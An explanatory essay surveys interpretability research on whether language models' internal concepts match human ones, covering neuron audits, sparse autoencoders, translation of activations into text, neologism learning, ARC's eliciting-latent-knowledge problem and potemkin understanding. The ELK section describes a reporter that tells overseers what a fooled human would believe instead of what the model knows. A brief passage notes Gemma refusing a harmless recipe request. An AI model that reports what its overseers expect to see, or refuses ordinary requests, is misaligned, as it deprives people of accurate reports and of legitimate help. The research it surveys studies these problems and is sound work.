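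Human categories also have better and worse examples. Most people consider a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin. A language model that correctly classified both as birds might still place them equally close to the centre of its "bird" category, or put the penguin closer because people write so much about penguins. Testing whether a model's categories have the same members as ours would not detect this difference. Researchers would have to ask people to rank birds by typicality and compare that ranking with each bird's distance from the centre of the model's category.

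### Symbols inside vectors

Sharing the concept "dog" is only part of sharing a way of thinking, because people also combine concepts into structures. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts. A network that only added up a list of numbers for each word would represent both sentences identically.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks solve this problem with fillers and roles. The fillers are the elements of a structure, here "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and the roles are their positions, here subject, verb and object. In the simplest version, each role has its own slots. Leaving out the verb, let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3), with two slots for the subject followed by two for the object:

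- cats chase dogs: (2, 1, 1, 3)
- dogs chase cats: (1, 3, 2, 1)

Plain addition would give (3, 4) for both. A real network could stretch and rotate the four numbers until no slot was recognisable, but the structure would remain, and later layers could easily undo the change.

To look for this structure, McCoy and colleagues trained a second model that could produce only encodings of this kind, and made its encodings as close as possible to the network's own. They then replaced the network's encodings with the second model's and checked whether the network's output stayed the same. The output changed little or not at all in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven language models. They studied one of the language models, GPT-OSS, in more depth, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

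They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the doctor's role to the lawyer's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The method also worked for new combinations of word and role. The second model could encode sentences with "scientist" as the subject even when it had never seen one during its own training, which would not have been possible with a separate entry for every combination.

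These results count against the idea that present language models are structurally alien in Eklund's sense, at least on tasks like these. The networks' activations don't look like a sentence diagram, but the networks' behaviour depends on something very similar to one. But McCoy and colleagues chose domains that people have long described with symbols, and they had to propose roles before they could test them. An encoding built from familiar roles can work well on sentences about doctors and lawyers even if the network organises other subjects in ways that no linguist or logician has proposed.

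## How much of a model's internal content can be put into human words?

We can find familiar concepts in a network without knowing what share of its internal content they make up. Estimates of that share range from about 6% to about 90%, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Counting neurons that make sense

The highest figure is for single neurons, the units that each compute one number in a layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and the audit behind these estimates preliminary.

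A pole appears to be one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. A neuron in a model like Qwen3 multiplies two numbers, so its activation might be 2 × 3 = 6 on one text and 2 × (−3) = −6 on another. If a neuron is positive on recipes and negative on tax law, each pole has one job, but someone counting whole neurons might say the neuron has two unrelated jobs. Counting poles can therefore give a higher figure than counting neurons.

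In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, even by its most generous measure. GPT-2 XL is a much older model, and as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. Because both GPT-2 XL figures are for the same model, most of the rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be due to newer models being easier to interpret. It must come from better tools or a looser standard for what counts as understood, and these figures don't separate the two.

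One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, illustrates both possibilities. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and others presented it in 2020 as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while round shapes reduce its activation. The new label also explains why some images, such as a dobermann's face, do not activate the neuron.

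A more puzzling neuron, in a language model, responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Translating the Bengali also led him to "pr".

These examples are persuasive, but someone who looks hard enough for a common theme will often find one. A neuron in Google's Gemma-2-2b-it responds to subtraction and negative numbers, and also to phrases about time such as "it wasn't until years later". We could say that it responds to gaps between quantities, but that description may fit only the examples we have already seen.

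Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense, so we can explain how the grouping arose, but we have no concept that matches it and no use for one. The audit's main category allows small related offshoots, so the 90% of poles that people can make sense of may include some slightly unfamiliar groupings like this one, which don't quite match human concepts.

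It also depends on thresholds, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak responses makes the neuron seem to do more things. He examined some sets of neurons more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He included an overall score mainly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

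The interpretable share can also depend on the network's design. Cammarata found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. When he retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but were still broadly interpretable.

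IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also has an objection that would apply even if every label were right. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Five hundred neurons form 124,750 pairs, and we can't learn what any of those pairs does from a list of 500 labels. The essay's promised technical companion paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the debate. Until it does, outsiders can't check how the audit assigned its labels.

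### What sparse autoencoders label and what they leave out

Researchers can also ask how many of a sparse autoencoder's features have sensible labels, and how much of the activations those features reproduce. Suppose a layer's activations are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the autoencoder reconstructs them as (2.0, 1.0, 0). The squared error is 0.25 and the sum of the squared activations is 5.25, so about 5% is missing. Even if every feature has a perfect label, the labels don't describe the missing part.

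The part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may be noise, familiar content in a form that the autoencoder handles badly, or a distinction that nobody has thought of. We can't tell which from the size of the error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has suggested that much of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

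A feature's label can be simpler than what the feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. Suppose such a feature is active on 1,000 passages. The 50 that activate it most strongly all mention God, but only 300 of the other 950 do. A researcher who reads only those 50 will think the label fits perfectly, though it fits only 35% of the 1,000.

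Sparse autoencoders applied to language models with random weights have still produced features with plausible labels. Researchers often could not tell from the usual summary scores whether an autoencoder had found anything the network had learned in training. One proposed explanation is that the text already has structure that gives rise to such features, and a random network largely preserves it. For example, the word "sparrow" always starts as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

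A plausible label is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless a network with random weights lacks a comparable feature. The protein language model discussed earlier passed this kind of test for its more complex biological features. Counting only the labels that go beyond what random weights produce would give a lower but more meaningful figure for the share of a model's content that can be put into words.

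### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's activity is in a form the model can readily put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for every token in the model's vocabulary. Strengthening that direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

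To find these directions, they calculate how a small change in the activations *h* at one layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the final layer at that position and every later one, *t*′. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

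They then apply the average matrix to the activations they want to read, and score every token with *W*, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into token scores:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*)).

Norm is a rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the score of "orange" by 2 in each of three contexts, while strengthening another changes it by +6, −3 and −3. The average effects are 2 and 0, so only the first direction generally tends to make the model say "orange".

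In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the highest-scoring tokens included "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words was in its output.

A vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so one could probably rebuild any activations with enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of points that such combinations can reach. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activations, though the exact share depends on how many directions they allow.

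They found a similar share for individual concepts. They recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. With 16 directions allowed, the J-space part made up a median of 6–7% of the result.

This small part nevertheless has nearly all the influence on which concept the model names. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another, such as rugby for soccer. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concepts, the new one was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remaining parts, rescaled to the same strength, did so in only 5%, and in none when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space later. A representation's share of variance is therefore a poor measure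 of how much it matters.

People probably have words for at least some of the other 93%. In another experiment, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked only for the next word, it supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten tokens at any point in the passage. When asked for the part of speech instead, the model answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three points. Both times, the model evidently used a grammatical category that people have a word for.

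Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using its J-space still produced fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts, but lost its higher-order abilities. People routinely describe grammar and simple facts, so the J-space figure measures the content the model is ready to output in words, which may be far less than the content people could describe. The lens also misses some content the model could output in words, because each direction stands for a single token and many concepts need several. The lens's results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

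### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder gives a more direct measure of what words can carry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single position and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, reads the paragraphs without seeing the original activations and tries to reproduce them. The researchers train the two together to reduce the squared error, and report the result as

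1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activations).

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means they are perfect. If the average squared distance from the mean is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7.

Training begins with summaries of the text, written by another language model that has not seen the activations. After this stage the score is usually 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8. A few paragraphs of prose can therefore preserve 60–80% of the variance at the layers tested, which are about two-thirds of the way through each of three Claude models. Much of what the prose preserves may be a description of the input, since text in the style of ordinary summaries already achieves about half of the final score.

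The loss depends partly on how long the translators were trained, so it isn't a fixed limit on what language can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount. The score can't exceed 1, but the translators had probably not reached their best performance when training stopped. Some of the remaining loss may also involve familiar details that take too long to write down.

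The score could also be too high, because a text can carry information that isn't part of its meaning. For example, the order of the paragraphs could work as a code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in what the words mean.

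In the extreme case, a text that listed the activations digit by digit would allow a perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. The training includes a penalty that helps keep the text readable, so the result measures what a short piece of fairly ordinary prose can preserve. The writing still got worse as training went on.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. The verbalizer often made false claims about the input, and training did not make them less frequent. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. Claims about what the model is thinking usually can't be checked against any text.

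Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also intervened on the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activations mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time. The explanation described something that influences the model, but it was an incomplete account of the plan.

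### Would a concept without a name show up?

Methods that search a model for human concepts are very good at finding the overlap between its concepts and ours, but reveal little about how much lies outside that overlap. Pierucci and colleagues raise this problem of biased search. A probe requires labels, and a method called Network Dissection compares the units of an image network with a fixed list of objects, textures, colours and similar categories. If a network uses 1,000 distinctions, of which people can name 400, researchers might train probes for 100 of the named ones and find 95. Their success rate would be 95%, the same as if the network used a million distinctions.

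The measurements in this section avoid the problem to different degrees.

| Measurement | Where the units come from | What counts as success | What a nameless distinction would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron audit | The network itself | Someone finds one main job | A neuron not yet understood, or one with a loose label |
| Sparse autoencoder labels | Training to reconstruct activations | Someone finds a label that fits | A feature with no label, or a misleading one |
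| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Training to reconstruct activations | Small error | A feature, or part of the error |
| Jacobian lens | The model's vocabulary | Readable tokens | Missing, or a puzzling list of tokens |
| Natural language autoencoder | Whole activations | Small error after translation into text | Part of the error |

The neuron audit has an advantage over probes because it does not use labels to choose what to examine. But its score depends on someone finding a suitable description, and they could easily give an unfamiliar distinction the name of a familiar one that overlaps with it. Sparse autoencoder labels have the same weakness. The reconstruction score avoids it because it does not depend on labels, but an autoencoder can reconstruct a distinction as a feature even when people have no name for it, so a good score is little evidence of how much people could name.

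The natural language autoencoder comes closest to escaping the bias, because no one has to guess in advance which distinctions prose can't convey. If such a distinction affects the activations, the reconstruction should be worse. However, noise, details that take many words to describe, and imperfect training also add to the reconstruction error, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. The reconstructor is also a copy of the model under study, so a word may activate associations in it that the word doesn't have for a person. Paraphrasing the text only partly tests for this, because a paraphrase can preserve the same associations. A human reader might therefore learn less from the text than the reconstruction score suggests.

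Units that researchers have already labelled could also track unnamed distinctions. The Titanic neuron in Cammarata's audit seemed to have some unrelated functions, because it responded to passages that were not about the ship. The next word in those passages was often "boat". The tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text, while the neuron was responding to what came next. "Titanic" described the strongest activations well but left out part of what the neuron was tracking. Cammarata could correct the description because the missing part was a common English word.

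## How can a representation without a human name be studied?

Researchers can locate a structure and measure its effects by experiment before they know what the structure means. The missing part of the Titanic neuron's function had an easy name, "boat". Without such a name, researchers could still have recorded which passages activated the neuron, switched it off and measured how the model's predictions changed.

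### Locating first, interpreting last

Pierucci and colleagues propose a way of searching for xeno-representations that leaves interpretation until the end:

1. Find a stable structure, such as a direction or a curve in the activations, that recurs across prompts and datasets. Nobody decides beforehand what it should mean.
2. Intervene on it, and make random changes of the same size for comparison.
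3. Repeat the intervention on fresh data, with the procedure and the outcome measure fixed in advance.
4. Map its geometry, including its shape, its neighbours and the changes that leave it unaffected.
5. Look for a meaning in human terms.

Suppose a team finds a direction in a model that no label fits and calls it K8. Strengthening K8 changes the model's choice of tool in 30 of 100 tasks. If random directions of the same length change it in 28, the team has mostly learned that the model is easy to disturb. If they change it in only 4, K8 probably has an effect of its own. The team can also measure outcomes that people would not usually look for. Pierucci and colleagues suggest, for example, measuring whether the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*.

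Fresh data matter because the search is wide. A team that tests 1,000 structures against 20 outcomes makes 20,000 comparisons, and about 20 will pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance. Switching a structure off also requires care. If its activation normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero may put the network in a state it never otherwise enters, which is different from removing the representation.

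A representation with a good label still needs to be tested by intervention. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages with exact rules. In these experiments, sparse autoencoder features matched recognisable properties of the input but could have little influence on the network's computation.

The last step is the weakest, because someone else might explain K8 a year later. The programme is also still a proposal. The September 2026 paper reports no experiments of its own, so it contains no confirmed xeno-representation.

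### Signs that a concept is missing

To find where a model may be using an unnamed concept, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for places where a missing concept makes familiar ones contradict each other. They imagine someone who believes the earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from the North Pole and its distance from the South Pole. This person expects that moving towards one pole should mean moving away from the other. But a diver who goes straight down at the equator gets closer to both, which can't be explained without the missing concept of depth.

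To find such cases in a network, they compare the directions for two known concepts with each feature of a sparse autoencoder. Let *Z* be the similarity between the two concepts, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ their similarities to the feature, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The two concepts and the feature are "frustrated", a term from the physics of magnets, if *Z* and *S*₁ × *S*₂ have opposite signs. For example, if the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.7, and their similarities to depth are −0.6 and −0.5, the product is +0.3, so the signs conflict and the strength of the frustration is 0.3.

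In simulations, the ordinary similarity between directions didn't reliably reveal the problem, but a second measure did. It counts a direction only to the extent that it affects the answer to a particular question, such as whether a buried treasure is within a certain distance. It also weights each case by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to "yes", so cases where the network is undecided count more. The weight is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 99%.

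Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks, using models that must reach their answers through named concepts. For detecting sarcasm in news headlines, they supplied positive and negative sentiment but left out the sentiment's intensity. For telling gulls from terns in photographs, they supplied two visible features of the birds but left out whether the wing had a solid pattern. In both tasks, the two supplied concepts were more frustrated without the third than with it.

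This evidence is weak. Both differences have a *p*-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They come from ten splits of the data in which any two training sets share eight-ninths of their examples, so the ten results are far from independent. The researchers also knew which concept was missing each time and had chosen concepts they knew would conflict. A missing concept unrelated to the known ones would cause no conflict. The method may be able to show that a list of concepts is incomplete, but these tests did not uncover a concept that nobody had named.

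### A new word for the model

Researchers who have found an unfamiliar distinction need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. They assume that human and machine concepts differ.

One reason Hewitt and colleagues give for coining new words is that familiar ones encourage wishful thinking. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. The name suggests that the network has our concept of sentiment, while a new label would remind everyone that the match is only partial. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be possible,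 but think it would be too cumbersome to use.

Naming a representation doesn't explain it, as the "gloobish" example showed. But here the model can use the word too, so researchers can put it into sentences and see how the model responds. In one experiment, Gemma, an open model from Google, wrote several answers to each question and rated them. The researchers used its highest- and lowest-rated answers to train a word for Gemma's own idea of "good". Gemma later gave its "extremely good" answers an average rating of 3.8 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The difference in ratings is modest, and a comparison with the ordinary word "good" would show how much the new word adds.

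The method, neologism learning, makes a very small change to the model. Researchers add one token and train only its embedding *e*, the list of numbers that represents it, choosing *e* to

minimise the average of *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻),

where *x* is a request containing the new word, *y*⁺ is an answer that shows the concept, and *y*⁻ is an ordinary answer. The loss *L* falls as the model becomes more likely to give *y*⁺ instead of *y*⁻. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

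### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked the model to explain its new words. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way.

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma-3-4B a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. The model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". "Give me a lack answer" sounds like a mistake, but it reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, 65% of the way to the training answers. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu named three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." The prompt also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model that had never been given the new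 word, reducing its median answer from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

The effect on a second model is surprising, but some other nouns had a similar effect, so it doesn't show that "lack" means "brief" to machines. Asking Gemma for a "text" answer closed 60% of the same gap and asking for a "statement" answer closed 86%, while "record" had no effect. Perhaps many nouns that fit awkwardly into this sentence happen to shorten the answer. Randomly chosen nouns would be a useful control, for the same reason that K8 needed random directions.

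The researchers tested seven concepts in all. The percentages below show how far each wording moved Gemma from its normal answers towards the training answers.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
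| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The row for "like" is the most relevant to nameless representations. The new word made Gemma use "like" as often as the training answers did, but the description produced less than a third of this effect. A model can evidently act on a distinction it can't describe well, even a trivial one.

Gemma's suggested synonyms for that word included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The researchers had started its embedding from the word "single", so the synonyms probably reflected that starting point. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

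A description can also pass the test by exaggerating. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. The resulting answers averaged about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training answers. Another limitation is that Gemini-2.5-Flash composed the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and it may have picked up clues from how Gemma wrote as well as from what it said.

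People already have all seven of these concepts. The researchers came closer to a machine's own distinction with a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People can define this property but can't tell by reading whether an answer has it. With the new word, 66.7% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But with a word for "short", trained alongside it, 72.2% qualified, so much of what Gemma learned may have been to keep answers short. Gemma seems to have learned something else too, because adding the "probable" word to a request for answers containing numbers raised the share that qualified as more probable from 10.2% to 24.4% without increasing the share of short answers.

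These results suggest that neologism learning is promising for referring to a pattern but less reliable for finding out what the pattern is. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an essay on the work, acknowledges that it is not yet known under what conditions models can describe their new words.

### Translating between two pictures of the world

Sometimes people only need to know what a system's unfamiliar knowledge implies for an ordinary question. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on how to find this out, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. ARC identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

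ARC's example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system, the predictor, predicts very accurately what the security cameras will show. Its owners train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can check the reporter's answers only in situations they understand themselves. Two different reporters could pass this training.

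| What will happen | What the camera will show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The direct translator reports what the predictor's states imply about the diamond, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains this difference with two networks of probabilities, one for the AI system and one for the person. The simulator translates only the observations, then infers the rest as the person would.

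Suppose the person thinks there is a 1% chance of theft, and that a thief would fake the picture one time in 50. If the camera shows the diamond, the probability that it is still there is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.02), or 99.98%. The simulator therefore answers "yes", even if the predictor's states clearly represent the theft. More training examples may not help, because if the owners are fooled by a fake picture and label it "yes", training will penalise the translator for correctly answering "no".

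ARC offered prizes for solutions. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator distinguishes situations that the simulator does not. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that randomises its behaviour, which would make its answers vary a lot without making them more accurate.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to detect when a familiar prediction has an unusual cause. The predictor normally expects to see the diamond because nobody will touch it. If it reaches the same prediction by an unusual internal route, that could be a reason to raise an alarm. This doesn't require a complete translation, but an alarm wouldn't tell the owners what was wrong, and harmless novelty could also set it off. ARC presented the approach as an informal description of its research. EleutherAI's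 *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction to a later project, says there is still no surefire way to understand what trained systems believe. These follow-ups narrow the problem, but none provides a general way to ensure that a reporter translates.

The diamond problem is easier than interpreting a xeno-representation in one respect, because the question is whether the diamond is "still there", and that is a human concept. The predictor might represent the theft through distinctions that nobody can name, but the reporter would only have to translate what those distinctions imply about the diamond.

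### A flexible enough map fits almost anything

All attempts at translation depend on a map between a network's states and something people understand. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a successful map can prove little. The paper examines causal abstraction, in which researchers propose an algorithm and try to match its variables to parts of a network's activations. To test the match, they take the part matched to one variable when the network runs on one input, copy it into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. This test intervenes on the network, so it seems to give stronger evidence than a probe can.

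They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof requires conditions they consider reasonable, such as that different inputs produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer.

For example, one tiny network takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if they differ. Its internal state is a single number.

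| *a* | *b* | Internal state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

Alice claims that the internal state stores *a* and *b* separately, and she uses this table as her map. To change *a* from 0 to 1 while *b* stays at 0, she replaces 0.13 with 0.58, and the output changes from 0 to 1 as she predicted. Bob claims that the network has already computed the answer and stores it together with *b*. To change the answer from 0 to 1 while *b* stays at 0, he makes the same replacement, and his prediction is also correct. Both claims pass every test of this kind, and they would do so with any four different numbers, because the table gives the right number for each combination of values.

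Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models. In a text where Juana and Kristi find a mango, a model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, recording the order of the names. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the algorithm matched a model with 410 million weights nearly perfectly throughout training, even at the start, when the weights were random. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A network with random weights can't do this task, so the map must have supplied the solution.

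Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. These maps could only rotate or reflect the activations, so they had little ability to solve the task themselves. When such a map succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation. This conclusion depends largely on the restriction placed on the maps.

But a linear map can also miss a variable that the network does represent. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse in the third layer, while non-linear maps did well in every layer. The network may have stored the variables in a form that the linear maps couldn't use, or the non-linear maps may have reconstructed them. The same uncertainty applies to the non-linear Othello probes. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

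The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one experiment, even the non-linear map stayed at about 50% accuracy, probably because it was too small. But the maps for the mango task did work on held-out examples, so testing on held-out data isn't enough. Researchers should also try the same kind of map on a network with random weights, and report how the match improves as the map becomes more complex. These checks are especially important for a representation with no human name, because nobody has an independent idea of its meaning to help them tell whether a pattern comes from the map or the network.

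## How should knowledge be tested if it is not organised as ours is?

A test of behaviour doesn't require matching a network's activations to human concepts, because the examiner looks only at the answers. But nobody can ask every possible question, so the examiner needs a reason to think that a few answers are a good guide to the rest. We have such a reason with people, but it may not apply to machines.

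### Why a short examination works for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the haiku, a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables, to explain why a short test can show whether a person understands a concept. Someone who thinks the middle line should have eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. People misunderstand the haiku in only a few ways, so a correct answer to a well-chosen question can rule them all out.

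More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. In this simplified example, people have only the first three interpretations:

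| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about a frog | 5-8-5 poem about a frog | 5-7-5 poem about a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| "The middle line has eight syllables" | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| "Any three lines will do" | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Imaginary machine | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

For people, the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation rejects it. The machine also rejects it, but wrongly rejects the poem about a train as well. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

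"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that human exams are valid tests for language models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. It would be enough for every machine misunderstanding to also be a human one. Even without this condition, a model that does well on a sample of exam questions should do well on other questions of the same kind. But it may not do well on other tasks, which are usually the ones we care about.

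### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, write new ones, and edit texts so that they did or did not fit the concept.

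The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing would give the wrong answer half the time in classification, so the researchers doubled the share to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
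| Write | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

The study's main weakness is that it didn't give the same tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an online critique, makes this point, although its author doubts that people would do as badly. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people make them. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply. If people who define the sunk cost fallacy correctly also misjudge a quarter of the examples, a definition was never a keystone for that concept, and similar errors by a model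 are not evidence of alien understanding. Some of the answers were also matters of judgement, such as whether a post from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed a particular bias.

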